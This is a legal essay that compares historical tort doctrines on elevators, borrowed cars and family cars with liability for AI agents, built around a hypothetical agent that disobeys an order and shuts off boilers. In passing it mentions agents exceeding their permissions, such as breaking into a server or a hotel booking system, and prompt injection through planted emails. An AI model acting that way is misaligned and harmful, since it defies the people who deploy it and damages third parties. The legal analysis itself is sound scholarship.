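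In *Shellaberger v. Fisher* (1906), the elevator had worked as its makers intended and would not move unless the doors on every floor were closed and locked. The owner argued that upholding the verdict would make it negligent to run any push-button elevator without an operator. Judge Sanborn replied that an adult could not have won, because the danger of touching the wall of the shaft was obvious and doing so would be contributory negligence. A small child could not appreciate the danger, and several small children lived in the building. A city ordinance also required owners to employ an operator over sixteen.

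By this reasoning, a deployer is not careless merely because no person supervises its agent. It may be careless if the people at risk cannot protect themselves, and in that respect the clinic is more like the child than the adult. The operator had also kept children from playing with the elevator, which was easy to overlook when he left. Similarly, a human caretaker who visited the boilers every morning would have noticed ice on a pipe, even if the firm had hired him for something else. Before a firm replaces such a person with an agent, it should find out what other harms the person was preventing.

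The change also affected what victims had to prove. In Marker's case, the jury had to decide whether an operator had started the car too soon. In July 1970, the door of an automatic elevator in Manhattan closed on Adele Rogers, 71, and knocked her down as she stepped in. Her accident was much like Marker's, but the elevator had no operator, so the court asked whether the people responsible for the door had maintained it properly. Courts could likewise look for carelessness in how an AI agent was tested, updated and supervised.

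### Inspectors and safety codes

At the second trial over Griffen's death, the building's owner presented evidence that the installer, two insurance companies and the city had frequently inspected the elevator. One of them had inspected it hours before the accident and found it in good order. Both devices meant to cut the power had worked, yet the power had stayed on, and no witness could explain why. An expert called by Griffen's side had never heard of such an accident and could not suggest any precaution that would have prevented it.

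The jury again found for Griffen's side, but the judge set the verdict aside. In the second appeal in *Griffen v. Manice* (1902), Justice McLaughlin agreed with the judge because the owner had done all that an ordinary careful person would do. The inference of carelessness had been enough to send the case to a jury, but it could not overcome the evidence of the owner's care.

That result gives owners a reason to arrange inspections, but it could also lead them to buy ineffective ones. If a $30 inspection proved reasonable care, the building firm could avoid most of its $200 expected liability without making a flood any less likely. A court should therefore ask whether the inspection could have found the kind of failure that occurred. An inspector who checked that the agent's dashboard was working would have learned nothing about how the agent behaves in a frost. An insurer that must pay for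 a flood has more reason to inspect carefully than an inspector who earns the same fee whether or not there is a flood.

Inspectors also need a standard to inspect against. In 1921 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national safety code for elevators, which states and cities could adopt as law. Earlier local rules could be crude, such as Kansas City's ordinance, which required an operator even on an elevator designed to run without one. An operator would probably have saved Dorothy Fisher's leg, but a door on the car might have saved it too, and a rule that allowed either would have left room for better designs. A rule on agents could similarly require that no single command can cut off the heat to an occupied building in freezing weather, and let the deployer choose whether to meet that requirement with a lock, a second sensor or a person.

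The legal effect of breaking such a rule can vary. Sanborn treated the breach of the ordinance as evidence of negligence that the owner could rebut, whereas railroads could not excuse an illegal drawbar by proving they had been careful. A code for agents would also have to deal with updates, because an agent may be running on a different model a few days after inspection, while an elevator is still nearly the same machine. A certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model, unless someone repeats the tests.

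### The owner and the maintenance company

Joseph Asch owned a building in New York that he rented to manufacturers. He paid a contractor to run its elevators and supply the operators. In December 1905 an operator stepped out of an elevator on the ground floor while Frances Sciolaro, a garment worker carrying a bundle of clothes, was still inside. The elevator started upward for no known reason and crushed her against the top of the doorway.

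Asch argued that the contractor was responsible. In *Sciolaro v. Asch* (1910), Judge Werner held that a landlord's duty to run an elevator with reasonable care is non-delegable, like the duty to keep halls and stairs safe. Werner quoted a treatise that described such a duty as one "to do the thing, not merely to employ another to do it". Asch's care in choosing a contractor was no defense.

In Adele Rogers's case, the Otis Elevator Company maintained nine elevators for $1,310 a month. Its mechanic checked them two or three times a week, and the building's own staff were not allowed to repair them. The door was supposed to pull back at the slightest pressure, but a neighbor testified that it had often failed to in the previous six months. Rogers broke her pelvis in two places, and a jury awarded her $80,000 against the owner, the manager and Otis.

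Nobody identified a particular mistake by Otis. In *Rogers v. Dorchester Associates* (1973), Judge Breitel held that the jury could infer one from the door's earlier failures and Otis's complete control of maintenance. He distinguished a case in which a blown fuse had stopped an elevator, with no evidence that the fuse had ever blown before. The owner and manager were liable to Rogers because a housing statute made their duty non-delegable. But they had not been careless themselves, so Otis had to reimburse them in full. The judgment equaled about five years of Otis's fees for the building.

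This arrangement gave Rogers several parties to collect from and placed the final cost on the one that could have fixed the door. It would suit AI agents well if the developer keeps updating the model after selling it. The building firm resembles the owner because it cannot repair the model itself and must call the developer. If the firm had a non-delegable duty to its neighbors, the clinic could sue it without working out which company made the mistake. The firm would have reason to choose a developer with enough money to reimburse it, and the developer would have reason to train and test each update properly.

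But the firm is less innocent than Rogers's landlord, because it gave the agent access to the boiler switch. Breitel explained that parties who share the fault also share the cost. A court would probably divide the $200,000 between the firm and the developer, which would encourage the firm to restrict the agent's permissions and the developer to improve the model. The clinic would still have to show that one of them had been careless, because a non-delegable duty is not strict liability.

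Contracts could change this division of liability. Otis's contract excluded liability for consequential damages, but a New York statute prevented companies that maintain buildings from escaping liability for their own negligence. A software license might fall outside such a statute. If the license validly capped the developer's liability at the price of the software, the firm would pay almost all the damages for mistakes that only the developer could correct. The cap would not bind the clinic, just as a clause in the insurance company's lease did not bind Griffen.

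New York courts have also made it easier for owners to avoid liability. In *Camaj v. East 52nd Partners*, an elevator suddenly dropped soon after a mechanic serviced it. The court confirmed that the owner's duty was non-delegable but required proof that the owner knew or should have known of the problem. In a later case, reported in New York Appellate Digest's *The Elevator Company, by Contract, Had Complete Responsibility for Elevator Maintenance*, a court dismissed the claim against an owner and manager who had no such notice. If courts applied this notice requirement to agents, a deployer would have less reason to look for warning signs, and a neighbor could recover only from the developer if the flood came without warning.

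Monarrez (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, would put a duty like a common carrier's directly on the makers of self-driving cars. These companies do not transport the public for a living, but their software controls the trip, and they keep changing that software through remote updates. The argument about updates applies to an agent whose model runs on the developer's computers, but not to a model that a firm downloaded years ago and runs itself. The developer has no more control over that model than an elevator company has over an elevator it installed and never serviced. A duty based on updates could also tempt developers to stop providing them.

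### How far an elevator resembles an agent

Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, and Elon Musk of Tesla both compared driverless cars to elevators, according to Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Are Like Elevators* (2015). Urmson was talking about the cars' effect on cities, not about liability. Alex Ross, a Canadian lawyer, finds the legal comparison imperfect because people in elevators have less control than people in self-driving cars and less chance to foresee danger. The clinic had no control over the agent, so in that respect it is closer to the elevator passenger.

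A more serious difference is that an elevator makes very few choices. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that horses are a better comparison for self-driving cars because both interpret their surroundings and can act dangerously when they misunderstand them. An elevator door that closes on a person has malfunctioned whatever the circumstances, but shutting off a boiler can be the right decision, as in the earlier example of a gas leak.

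The elevator cases are therefore most useful for the parts of an agent's work that a fixed rule can cover, such as keeping the pipes in an occupied building above freezing. A court could treat a breach of that rule much as Breitel treated the door that did not pull back. If the agent had to choose between heating a clinic and heating a nursing home during a fuel shortage, a bad result would not by itself suggest that anyone had been careless.

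## Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine

Unlike an elevator, a car goes wherever its driver takes it, and the driver is often not the owner. When drivers of borrowed cars began to injure people, most American courts held that an owner who had only lent the car was not liable, because a car was not dangerous in itself. Florida's courts considered cars dangerous. Under their dangerous instrumentality doctrine, the owner of a dangerous machine is liable for the negligence of anyone the owner allows to use it. No other state's courts have adopted this rule for cars, though some legislatures have passed statutes with a similar effect.

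### A borrowed car in Atlanta

In September 1905, Percy Pybus, an unlicensed nineteen-year-old, drove a car at speed into a group of children playing in an Atlanta street and killed nine-year-old Branch Lewis Jr. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, whose son had let Pybus take it. Branch's mother, Rosa Lewis, sued Amorous and the two men who ran the garage where he kept the car.

Lewis argued that the defendants had made Pybus their agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, by letting him drive. Judge Powell disagreed in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), writing that a person allowed to drive a car is not thereby working for its owner. Lewis also compared cars to ferocious animals. Powell replied that people should instead fear "the ferocity of those who drive them". He wrote that cars were usually harmless until a person intervened, and that the judges who had ridden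 in one knew it sometimes would not move at all.

Powell conceded that moving cars were dangerous and hinted that Georgia should regulate them, as many other states did. But he held that the owner and the garage were too remote from the death. Pybus was a conscious and responsible person, and his carelessness was the immediate cause of the death. A criminal court had already convicted him of involuntary manslaughter.

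Jain (2004), in *Dangerous Instrumentality*, argues that courts ignored the design of the car by blaming only the driver. Inventors were already working on safer designs, such as a fender patented in 1909 with a scoop to catch a pedestrian. Jain thinks strict liability for owners would have involved manufacturers in the question of how a car's exterior injures people.

Powell's reasoning gives little protection to a firm that deploys an AI agent, because the agent can do harm without a human driver. The law also does not treat software as a responsible person. If the agent decides to shut off a boiler and this leads to a flood, that decision should not relieve the firm of liability in the way that Pybus's driving relieved Amorous of liability for the boy's death.

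### The cashier's errand

The Southern Cotton Oil Company let its cashier, Barrow, drive a company car into Pensacola every day to do its banking. The local manager knew that Barrow also used the car to take a young woman to work, and had not objected. According to *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (Carpenter, 1952), she asked him one day to fetch her raincoat from a nearby house. On that errand he hit Louis Anderson, who was riding a motorcycle, and a jury awarded Anderson $7,500. The company admitted that Barrow had driven negligently but denied that it had to pay for harm he caused on a personal errand.

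The company had a strong case under the ordinary rule on employers' liability, because fetching a raincoat was well outside the scope of a cashier's employment. But in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Supreme Court of Florida upheld the award by three votes to two, combining two older ideas.

The court relied partly on strict responsibility for dangerous things. The English legal writer Frederick Pollock had described a rule that people who expose their neighbors to extraordinary risk must in effect insure them against the harm, even if they have done nothing wrong. Courts had applied this rule to fire, floodwater and poisons, and later to loaded guns and explosives. To show that it should also cover cars, the court cited deaths in and around Chicago. Cars had killed five people there in 1905 and 420 in 1919, about twice as many as railroads killed that year. A leading textbook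 had used the 1905 figures to argue that cars were not especially dangerous, and its later editions kept that conclusion but dropped the figures.

The other idea came from the law on employers. The court quoted a Mississippi railroad case, which held that an employer who puts a dangerous machine in an employee's custody cannot shift responsibility for it to the employee. It also relied on Derby's case, in which a conductor took out a locomotive against orders.

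The court combined parts of strict responsibility and the ordinary rule on employers. An owner is liable however careful it was and whatever the purpose of the trip, but only if the driver was negligent. Under strict responsibility alone, the company would have had to pay even if Barrow had driven perfectly, while the ordinary rule on employers would have excused it because he was on a personal errand.

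The negligence requirement fits the court's distinction between machines and things like wild animals and explosives, which can injure people without anyone using them. The court wrote that a car in a garage is almost as harmless as a canary. The danger comes from how people drive it, so a victim must show that someone drove it badly. Carpenter found no case that had applied the doctrine to an employer without proof of negligence, and therefore considered its name something of a misnomer.

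The two dissenting judges accepted that there might be good reasons for such a rule, but thought that only the legislature should make it.

### What ends an owner's liability

In the 1920s the court briefly limited the doctrine to employees and others acting for the owner. It dropped that limit in 1931 in *Herr v. Butler*, where a man had lent his car to his adult son, who was visiting from another state. The son was not part of the owner's household, did not work for him and was not driving on his business. The owner was still liable because he had given permission.

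Owners are also liable when a driver disobeys their terms. In a 1952 case that Carpenter describes, used-car dealers let a customer try a car on a Sunday and told him to return it by Monday at the latest. He still had it on Thursday, when he injured someone. The dealers argued that their permission had run out, and later accused him of embezzlement, but the court held them liable. In 1959 it held a rental company liable for a driver whom the rental contract did not allow to use the car, because the company had agreed to let the car out of its immediate control.

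A driver's disobedience ends the owner's liability only if it amounts to theft or conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own), as Justice Polston explained in his dissent in the Supreme Court of Florida case *Rippy v. Shepard* (2012). Owners are also exempt when they leave a car with a repair shop, because they rarely control how mechanics use it.

### Golf carts and tractors

Mildred Meister was getting out of a golf cart on a Florida course when another cart hit it from behind and injured her. The other driver, Paul Fisher, said his brakes had failed. According to the appeals court in *Meister v. Fisher*, the Meisters dropped every claim against the country club except one based on the dangerous instrumentality doctrine. The club owned both carts, so its liability depended on whether a golf cart was dangerous enough for the doctrine to apply.

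In *Meister v. Fisher* (1984), the Florida Supreme Court held that a golf cart is a dangerous instrumentality. Justice Adkins reasoned that a carelessly driven cart could injure someone as seriously as a car on a highway, and that carts were very common in a state with so many tourists and retired people. Florida courts have also applied the doctrine to trucks, buses, airplanes and forklifts. A 2002 Florida Senate analysis of a bill on powered shopping carts cited *Meister*.

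*Rippy v. Shepard* involved a farm tractor that injured a man on private land. Two lower courts dismissed his claim. The Supreme Court of Florida revived it because state law defines a tractor as a motor vehicle and requires it to carry warning lights on highways, and because tractors are powerful and sometimes work beside public roads.

Polston complained that the doctrine no longer had a predictable test. Some courts counted accidents, some considered a machine's speed or size, and others considered how close to the public it usually operated. A forklift counted as a dangerous instrumentality even though it was not legally a motor vehicle, while a trailer, which was one, did not count. "What instrumentality would not seem more dangerous than a golf cart?" he asked. The majority denied that golf carts had become the standard, but agreed that no single test was decisive. A firm deciding how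 much to spend on a safer AI agent would find such a rule hard to use, because it could not tell beforehand whether the rule covered its agent.

### The father, the mother and the cap

In January 2015, 21-year-old Kyle Lambert was driving home when he hit a motorcyclist, Bruce Emerson, and left him quadriplegic. Kyle's father, Keith, owned the car. His mother, Debbie, drove it most days and had told Kyle he could borrow it that evening. A jury put the damages at $27.4 million and found Emerson 25% at fault. After deductions for Emerson's share of fault and for medical and disability payments, the net judgment was $18.9 million.

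In Florida, an individual who lends out a car owes at most $100,000 for one person's injuries, plus up to $500,000 for economic losses, such as medical bills, if the driver has little or no insurance. Keith, the owner, therefore owed $600,000, about 3% of the judgment. The trial court ordered Debbie, like Kyle, to pay the full $18.9 million, because the cap protected only the owner and the jury had found that she was a bailee, meaning someone who holds another person's property for a particular purpose.

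Justice Couriel's opinion in *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023) held that Debbie owed nothing. He reasoned that liability generally follows legal ownership, and that Keith had already given the whole family permission to use the car. If Debbie were liable too, victims could get around the legislature's cap whenever a family shared a car. Justice Labarga dissented because he thought liability should depend on the decision to hand over the car, and Debbie had made that decision on the night of the accident.

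A cap like this would be harder to justify for AI agents. The statute protects owners because they are less responsible than the driver, and Kyle still owed Emerson the full amount, whether or not he could pay it. An AI agent owes nothing, so the victim would bear all losses above the cap unless the developer was also liable.

A $600,000 cap would also remove most of the owner's reason to buy a safer agent. Suppose a landlord's heating agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each winter of causing a tenant a $19 million injury. The expected harm is $190, but with the cap the landlord would expect to pay only $6. An agent with half the risk would prevent $95 of expected harm but save the landlord only $3. Florida's cap on lenders covers only individuals, so a company would expect to pay the full $190.

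### Handing over the boilers

To apply the doctrine to the flooded clinic, a court would first have to decide what the building firm entrusted to whom. If the agent is the car, its owner is unclear, since the firm may only license the software from its developer. It makes more sense to treat the boilers as the car and the agent as the driver. On that view, the firm entrusted the boilers to the agent by giving it access to their controls, which the account settings would prove. Carpenter notes that American courts once applied the doctrine to boilers, firearms and explosives in the hands of employees, but Florida's modern cases mostly involve vehicles.

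The firm manages buildings that may belong to other people. If liability followed ownership alone, the building's owner might pay for the flood, while the firm that chose the agent and set its permissions paid nothing. Couriel did not limit liability to owners, however. He distinguished families from businesses, and cited a 1954 case in which a rental company and the man who had rented its car were both liable after his wife drove it negligently. A firm that manages a building under a contract looks more like that man than like Debbie Lambert. Still, Labarga's approach would suit AI agents better, because the party that grants a permission can also withhold it.

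### A disobedient driver or a thief

The firm's order to leave the boilers alone would not protect it, because the firm gave the agent access to them and the agent misused that access. Similarly, the contract did not protect the rental company in 1959. It also would not matter whether the agent was still trying to save energy or had gone off on a frolic, as in Yao's comparison. Barrow was arguably on a frolic when he went to fetch the raincoat, and the oil company still had to pay. Florida's rule would therefore give a deployer more reason to care whether an agent follows its instructions than the ordinary rule on employers would.

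The theft exception is harder to apply. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers agents that commit crimes while pursuing a lawful goal. They may depart from their instructions because of misalignment, error or prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. Prompt injection is the closest of these to theft, because a person has taken control of the agent without the deployer's consent. If an email tricked the agent into shutting off the boilers, the firm could compare itself to the owner of a stolen car.

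That defense would give firms little reason to protect their agents from such emails, even though firms decide whose messages their agents read and what the agents may do in response. The clinic could still sue the firm for negligence in leaving the agent exposed. Powell would have had little sympathy for that claim, since he thought it defied common sense to call an owner negligent for leaving a car unlocked in a garage. A better rule might keep the firm liable when an attack comes through a channel the firm opened to the agent, but excuse it when someone breaks in with a stolen administrator password.

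### When nobody is driving

Florida's doctrine still requires a negligent driver, and software cannot legally be negligent. In the golf cart case, if Fisher had driven carefully and his brakes had really failed, Mildred Meister would have recovered nothing under the doctrine, and she had already given up her other claims against the club. Many failures by AI agents will look more like failed brakes than careless driving.

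A court could look for a careless human instead. If that was the employee who set up the agent, the firm would already be liable under the ordinary rule on employers. If the court treated the developer as the driver, the firm would have to pay for careless training and could then try to recover the money from the developer. The firm might reply that a developer updating its model is like a repair shop, but the comparison is weak because a car's owner gives up the car during repairs, while the firm keeps using the agent.

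The doctrine would work best if the court judged the agent's conduct by the standard for a human caretaker. Suppose a careful caretaker would have avoided three-quarters of the floods that agents cause. Of the $200 in expected flood damage each winter, the firm would bear $150 and its neighbors $50. An agent with half the risk would then save the firm $75, no matter how careful its managers had been. That is less than the $100 of harm prevented, but far more than the firm would save if it were liable only for floods that a court could trace to its own carelessness.

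### Agents as dangerous animals

The law could instead drop the negligence requirement and treat agents like wild animals. The Supreme Court of Florida refused to put cars in the same class as wild animals and explosives because those "may inflict injury without the immediate application of human aid". An agent left running overnight can also do this, so by the court's definition, an agent that controls boilers is closer to a wild animal than to a car. If courts accepted the comparison, the clinic would have to prove only that the agent caused the flood, and the firm would face the full $200.

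For domestic animals, however, a victim usually has to prove more. *Harvey v. Buchannan* (1904), a Georgia case about a vicious mule, required proof that the animal was dangerous and that its owner knew it. Under the rule quoted in *Carter v. Ide* (1972), a Court of Appeals of Georgia case, the owner must have reason to know that the animal tends to do the type of harm it did. The dog in that case had fought another dog and chased a cat before it attacked a boy, but there was no evidence that it had ever growled at a person, so the owner was not liable.

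Under that rule, the clinic might lose even if the agent had overspent its repair budget in November, because overspending is a different type of harm from freezing a neighbor's pipes. The rule would also discourage the firm from looking for warning signs, as New York's notice requirement does with elevator owners.

But a mistake by one copy of a model is a warning about every other copy, whereas one dog's behavior reveals little about other dogs. After one well-publicized flood, every firm using that model for heating would have reason to know of the danger, at least until the developer updated the model. Test results published by the developer could have the same effect, although a developer might then publish less to avoid alarming its customers.

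Krook proposes a criminal law rule that falls between the rules for the two kinds of animal. People who use agents would be strictly liable for crimes that result from commonly known risks. A similar civil rule would stop the building firm from benefiting by staying ignorant of such risks. Courts would have to decide when a risk had become common knowledge, which could be difficult with models that change every few months.

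### The kind of agent or its permissions

Florida's doctrine depends on the type of machine, much as the law on animals depends largely on species. A golf cart is a dangerous instrumentality wherever someone drives it. Classifying by type works reasonably well for cars, because almost any car can kill a pedestrian. But the same AI model may schedule window cleaning for one firm and run boilers for another. Strict liability for every use of the model would burden the first firm for no good reason.

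An agent's permissions are usually a better guide to its danger. The 1920 opinion gives this approach some support because it distinguished a car on the road from one in a garage. The Mississippi court it quoted also considered whether a machine was likely to cause serious injury when someone used it in the customary way. The court noted that an employer is not liable merely for giving a worker an ax, even though an ax can kill.

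A legislature could list the permissions that make an agent dangerous, such as control over heating, vehicles or industrial machinery. This would address much of Polston's complaint, because a deployer could check the list before using an agent. The deployer could also avoid the stricter rule by removing a listed permission. The building firm, for example, could remove its agent's access to the boiler switch.

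However, a capable agent can sometimes do more than its permissions suggest. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agent used its internet connection to break into a server that nobody had entrusted to it. A payment card can also let an agent act in the physical world. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands. In February 2026, an agent posted a listing for someone to meet its user, David, outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. A heating agent with a payment card could hire a plumber to close a valve the agent could not control itself.

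The list would therefore also have to account for the model's abilities. A weak model with internet access may only be able to look things up, while a stronger one with the same access can attack other people's computers. A legislature could apply the stricter rule to any agent that controls dangerous machinery, but to an agent with open internet access only if tests have shown that its model can break into computers.

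## The family purpose doctrine

Outside Florida, a car's owner was usually not liable just for lending it, which left a gap when the borrower was the owner's child. A parent is not liable for a child's wrongs just for being the parent. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees did not apply either, because a daughter who took her friends for a drive was not working for anyone. The victim could sue the daughter, but she often had no money.

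Some courts adopted the family purpose doctrine, which makes a head of household who supplies a family car liable for relatives' careless driving of it. They reasoned that a father who bought a car for his family's enjoyment had made that enjoyment his business, so a child who drove it was in effect working for him.

### Recreation as a father's business

The idea is older than the car. In an 1864 Kentucky case, a son was driving his two sisters to a picnic in their father's carriage when he ran into another carriage. The court treated him as his father's servant because he was doing work that a slave usually did.

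In *McNeal v. McKain* (1912), the Oklahoma Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a car. Paul McNeal, a minor, had injured someone while driving his sister and a guest of the family. The trial judge told the jury that a person's business could include his pleasures, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Paul's father. It did not decide whether the father would have been liable if Paul had been driving alone for fun.

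Washington's highest court went further in *Birch v. Abercrombie* (1913). Frances Abercrombie had given a lunch party in Spokane and was driving her guests home in her parents' electric car when it hit Julia Birch, who was crossing the street. The jury found that Frances was driving for her own pleasure. The court held that her parents could still be liable, because her father had bought the car for that kind of use. It saw no difference between Frances and a chauffeur hired to do the same driving. It reasoned that if owners were liable only for a chauffeur's carelessness, they would have a reason not to hire one, even if they knew their relatives drove badly. The court ordered a new trial only because the jury had heard that the parents were insured.

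The Tennessee Supreme Court relied more openly on practical reasons in *King v. Smythe* (1918). Dr. Smythe, a Memphis surgeon, let his adult son Frank, a medical student, use his car whenever he did not need it himself. Frank drove into King's car. The court did not think it mattered whether Frank's pleasure counted as his father's "business". It reasoned that a judgment against a son with no property "would be an empty form", and that the father could set conditions on the car's use or forbid it. Owners who expected to pay for accidents would also choose drivers more carefully.

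Courts now require three elements: a head of household supplied a vehicle for the family's general use, a family member was using it for a family purpose with the head's express or implied permission, and that driver was negligent. The head need not own the car. In *Smith v. Simpson* (1963), the North Carolina Supreme Court looked to who provided the car and had the right to control it. The driver could be a spouse, a niece or a more distant relative, as long as they really belonged to the household.

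### The courts that refused

New York's highest court rejected the doctrine in *Van Blaricom v. Dodgson* (1917), where an adult son who was out alone in the family car had killed someone. Chief Judge Hiscock found it contradictory to say that a person pursuing only his own ends was acting for somebody else. He added that nobody had argued that a man who kept a boat or a set of golf clubs for his family was in the business of entertaining them. He suspected that other courts were bending the law of agency because cars were dangerous. If owners ought to pay for harm caused by everyone they allowed to drive, he wrote, the legislature should say so. The legislature made owners liable in 1924, as a city judge noted in *Feitelberg v. Matuson* (1925).

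In *Watkins v. Clark* (1918), the Kansas Supreme Court held that a father who bought a car for his family had simply given them the right to use it. Justice Burch mocked the opposite view, that the family drove on the father's behalf, for treating a son's date as "father's little outing by proxy". He compared that view to the deodand, which had also punished owners for what their property did. According to Burch, people had feared the first cars and wanted owners always to pay, and this idea had "lingered" in judges' minds like a superstition after cars became ordinary.

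In *Arkin v. Page* (1919), twenty-year-old George Page was driving to a Chicago college to ask about summer courses when he ran over and killed a three-year-old girl. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed a $1,700 judgment against his father. The court called it "a fantastic notion" that a son amusing himself is his father's agent. Borrowing an example from a Missouri case, it reasoned that if someone kept a car for the members of a club, a member out for a drive would not be on the owner's business. The dissenters answered that a club has no family tie to the owner, and that people use golf clubs on private grounds but drive cars on public streets.

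The same court retreated two years later. It held a father liable because his daughter was driving to a cobbler's to fetch her shoes, according to Maurice Stewart's *Parents' Liability for Injuries Caused by Family Car*, a law-review note from the 1920s. The court distinguished her errand from George Page's trip by calling it an act of agency, though collecting shoes seems no more a father's business than enrolling in college.

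The critics had the stronger argument about agency, as modern courts largely admit. An Arizona court described the doctrine's basis in agency as "the purest of fictions". But the fiction concerned only the driver's relationship to the owner, and nobody doubted that a driver like Frank Smythe could be negligent. By contrast, the building firm's AI agent really does work for the firm but cannot legally be negligent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the law must move the duty to someone else, such as the deployer. Hiscock's advice to leave new liability to the legislature is more persuasive for AI agents than for family cars, because a court would have to invent the agent's wrong as well as decide who pays for it.

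### How many states kept it

In *Norton v. Hall* (1921), the Arkansas Supreme Court joined the state high courts that had refused to apply the doctrine in its broadest form. It counted sixteen such courts and twelve that had accepted the doctrine to some degree.

In 2011, the Arizona Supreme Court counted fourteen states, including its own, whose courts recognized the doctrine. At least nine jurisdictions had statutes that made parents liable for some young drivers or owners liable for any permitted driver. The Tennessee Supreme Court's list from the same year has sixteen states, including Tennessee. It adds Alaska, based on a 1950 federal decision, and Nevada, which the Arizona court had put among the states with statutes. On either count, fewer than a third of the states had kept the judge-made rule.

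### A son who broke the rules

Kenneth and Barbara Beck supplied an SUV for their seventeen-year-old son, Jason. After he had an accident, they told him not to drive his friends around. About a month later, his mother let him drive to a friend's house on the understanding that he would stay the night. Instead, he drove several friends around while they threw eggs at houses and parked cars. He took one girl home and was on his way to drop off another friend when he hit Amy Young's car and seriously injured her.

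In *Young v. Beck* (2011), the Arizona Supreme Court held parents liable for their son Jason's driving. They had argued that he was driving for his own pleasure and against their orders. The court replied that one family member's pleasure is generally a family purpose, and that parents do not have to approve every route. If breaking a rule ended their liability, parents could protect themselves with "general, unrealistic, or unenforced limitations". An owner who sets private limits must see that the driver follows them. The court did not hold that parents are liable however grossly a child departs from their permission.

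The Becks also relied on an Arizona law under which each wrongdoer generally pays only for its own percentage of the fault. That argument failed too, because their liability was vicarious. They had no fault of their own to measure and were liable for Jason's.

The building firm did much the same as the Becks when it told its agent never to touch the boilers but left it able to switch them off. By the Arizona Supreme Court's reasoning, the firm would have to enforce that order, which is easier for a firm than for a parent. The Becks could have kept Jason from carrying other passengers only by riding with him or taking away the keys, while the firm can block one command and let the agent do the rest of its work. If courts disregard unenforced limits, a deployer therefore has good reason to block the command and can do so with little difficulty.

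### A father who lived elsewhere

On Christmas Eve 2002, sixteen-year-old Paul Hill Jr. was driving his sister and her friend home from a shopping trip when he collided with a car in which Arlene Starr was a passenger. His parents had divorced that October, and the decree required his father to buy each child a car at sixteen and insure it. Paul lived with his mother, and his father had moved in with his own parents. Starr dropped her claim against Paul and pursued one against his father.

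In *Starr v. Hill* (2011), the Tennessee Supreme Court identified two purposes for the doctrine. It encourages parents to control how their children drive, and it gives the victim another "pocket" to collect from. The court thought the state's insurance law was no substitute, because it required only $25,000 of coverage for one person's injuries and about a fifth of Tennessee drivers had no insurance.

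The father was a head of household even though he lived elsewhere, because he was related to Paul and had a duty to support him. Both parents can be heads of household at the same time. The father had meant the car only for Paul, but it still served a family purpose because it gave the family another means of transportation.

Control was harder to determine. The father testified that Paul could use the car for whatever he liked, but also that he relied on Paul's mother to set the limits. Under the divorce agreement, the parent a child was staying with made day-to-day decisions, while both parents decided on extracurricular activities. The court therefore sent the case to trial on whether driving was a day-to-day matter or an extracurricular activity. The father's liability was still undecided more than eight years after the accident.

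Starr could also have ended up with no claim against either parent. If the jury found that only the mother controlled Paul's driving, the father would not be liable, nor would the mother, because she had not supplied the car.

### The head of household for an AI agent

The party that supplies an AI agent can also be different from the party that controls it. In the flooded clinic example, the developer trained the agent, the firm supplied it with access to the boilers, and an employee, perhaps a facilities manager, gave it day-to-day instructions.

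*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) uses parents and children as a model for AI liability and divides the parent's role among several parties. The owner of the hardware could be vicariously liable, the trainer liable for careless training, and others liable for entrusting the agent with a task or supervising it badly. This division helps identify who might be at fault, but most of it falls outside the family purpose doctrine. The courts asked who had supplied the car and could have withheld it, not whether Dr. Smythe had brought up his son well or how the Becks had taught Jason to drive.

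By that test, the building firm is the head of household, because it gave the agent access to the boilers and can revoke it. The developer is more like a driving school, which would be liable only for its own careless teaching. The facilities manager supplies nothing and works for the firm, which is already liable if the manager carelessly gives a bad instruction.

Liability is less clear when employees use the agent privately. Suppose a firm allows personal use, and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system to get an employee a room for a vacation. The ordinary rule on employers would probably excuse the firm, because the employee's vacation is not its business. Under the reasoning in *Birch v. Abercrombie*, the firm has made its employees' convenience its business and should be liable. This is close to the club-car liability that the Illinois Supreme Court thought absurd, though a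 firm has more control over its agent than a club's benefactor has over a member out for a drive.

As it stands, the doctrine would not apply to the building firm. Courts have limited it to families. In *Alosi v. Hewitt*, as summarized by the law firm JSH, an Arizona appeals court refused to extend it to a man's girlfriend who worked for his company. A company is not automatically exempt, but the company in *Durso v. A. D. Cozzolino, Inc.* (1941) was a family company, and its manager's daughter had negligently driven a car it owned. The Connecticut Supreme Court saw "no valid distinction" between such a car and one that a relative owned, in a passage later quoted in *Shaker v. Shaker*.

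A legislature could apply the doctrine to AI agents without requiring kinship. Courts look for a duty to support the driver partly because whoever supports a child probably has more money than the child. An agent has no money and depends on others for its computing power, so that reason applies even more strongly to agents.

The legislature would need to avoid the gap in the Hill family's case. If the developer ran the agent as a service and controlled its settings, the firm could argue that it had no control, and the developer could argue that it never supplied the boilers. The statute should make either supply or control enough for liability, and let the two companies divide the cost between themselves.

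### What a general-purpose agent is for

The family purpose requirement once limited liability. The Arkansas court noted in *Norton v. Hall* that most decisions accepting the doctrine involved a driver carrying other family members. By the time of the Becks' case, it was enough that Jason was transporting himself. The Becks objected, largely correctly, that the requirement means nothing if a driver's own pleasure counts.

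The doctrine would cover even more if it were applied to AI agents. According to The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, companies are building agents for anything from organizing a parent's household schedule to carrying out an investment bank's financial strategy. If a firm gives its staff an agent for whatever they need, almost everything the agent does for them serves the firm's purpose. Even the building firm's more specialized agent shut off the boiler to cut energy costs, as the firm wanted. The firm could argue that the agent acted outside its purpose only if the agent had done something unrelated to its job, such as taking over the clinic's computers to run calculations nobody had requested.

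A purpose test would at least make deployers liable for more when they put an agent to more uses, which could encourage them to buy narrower agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a proposal that might have the opposite effect, a higher standard of care for agents built for one field than for general-purpose agents working in the same field. It warns that this might leave specialized agents to companies with fewer resources, whose agents could be less safe. A narrow purpose is useful only if the software enforces it, because a contract term alone is no better than the Becks' rule about friends.

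### When the agent lets another agent drive

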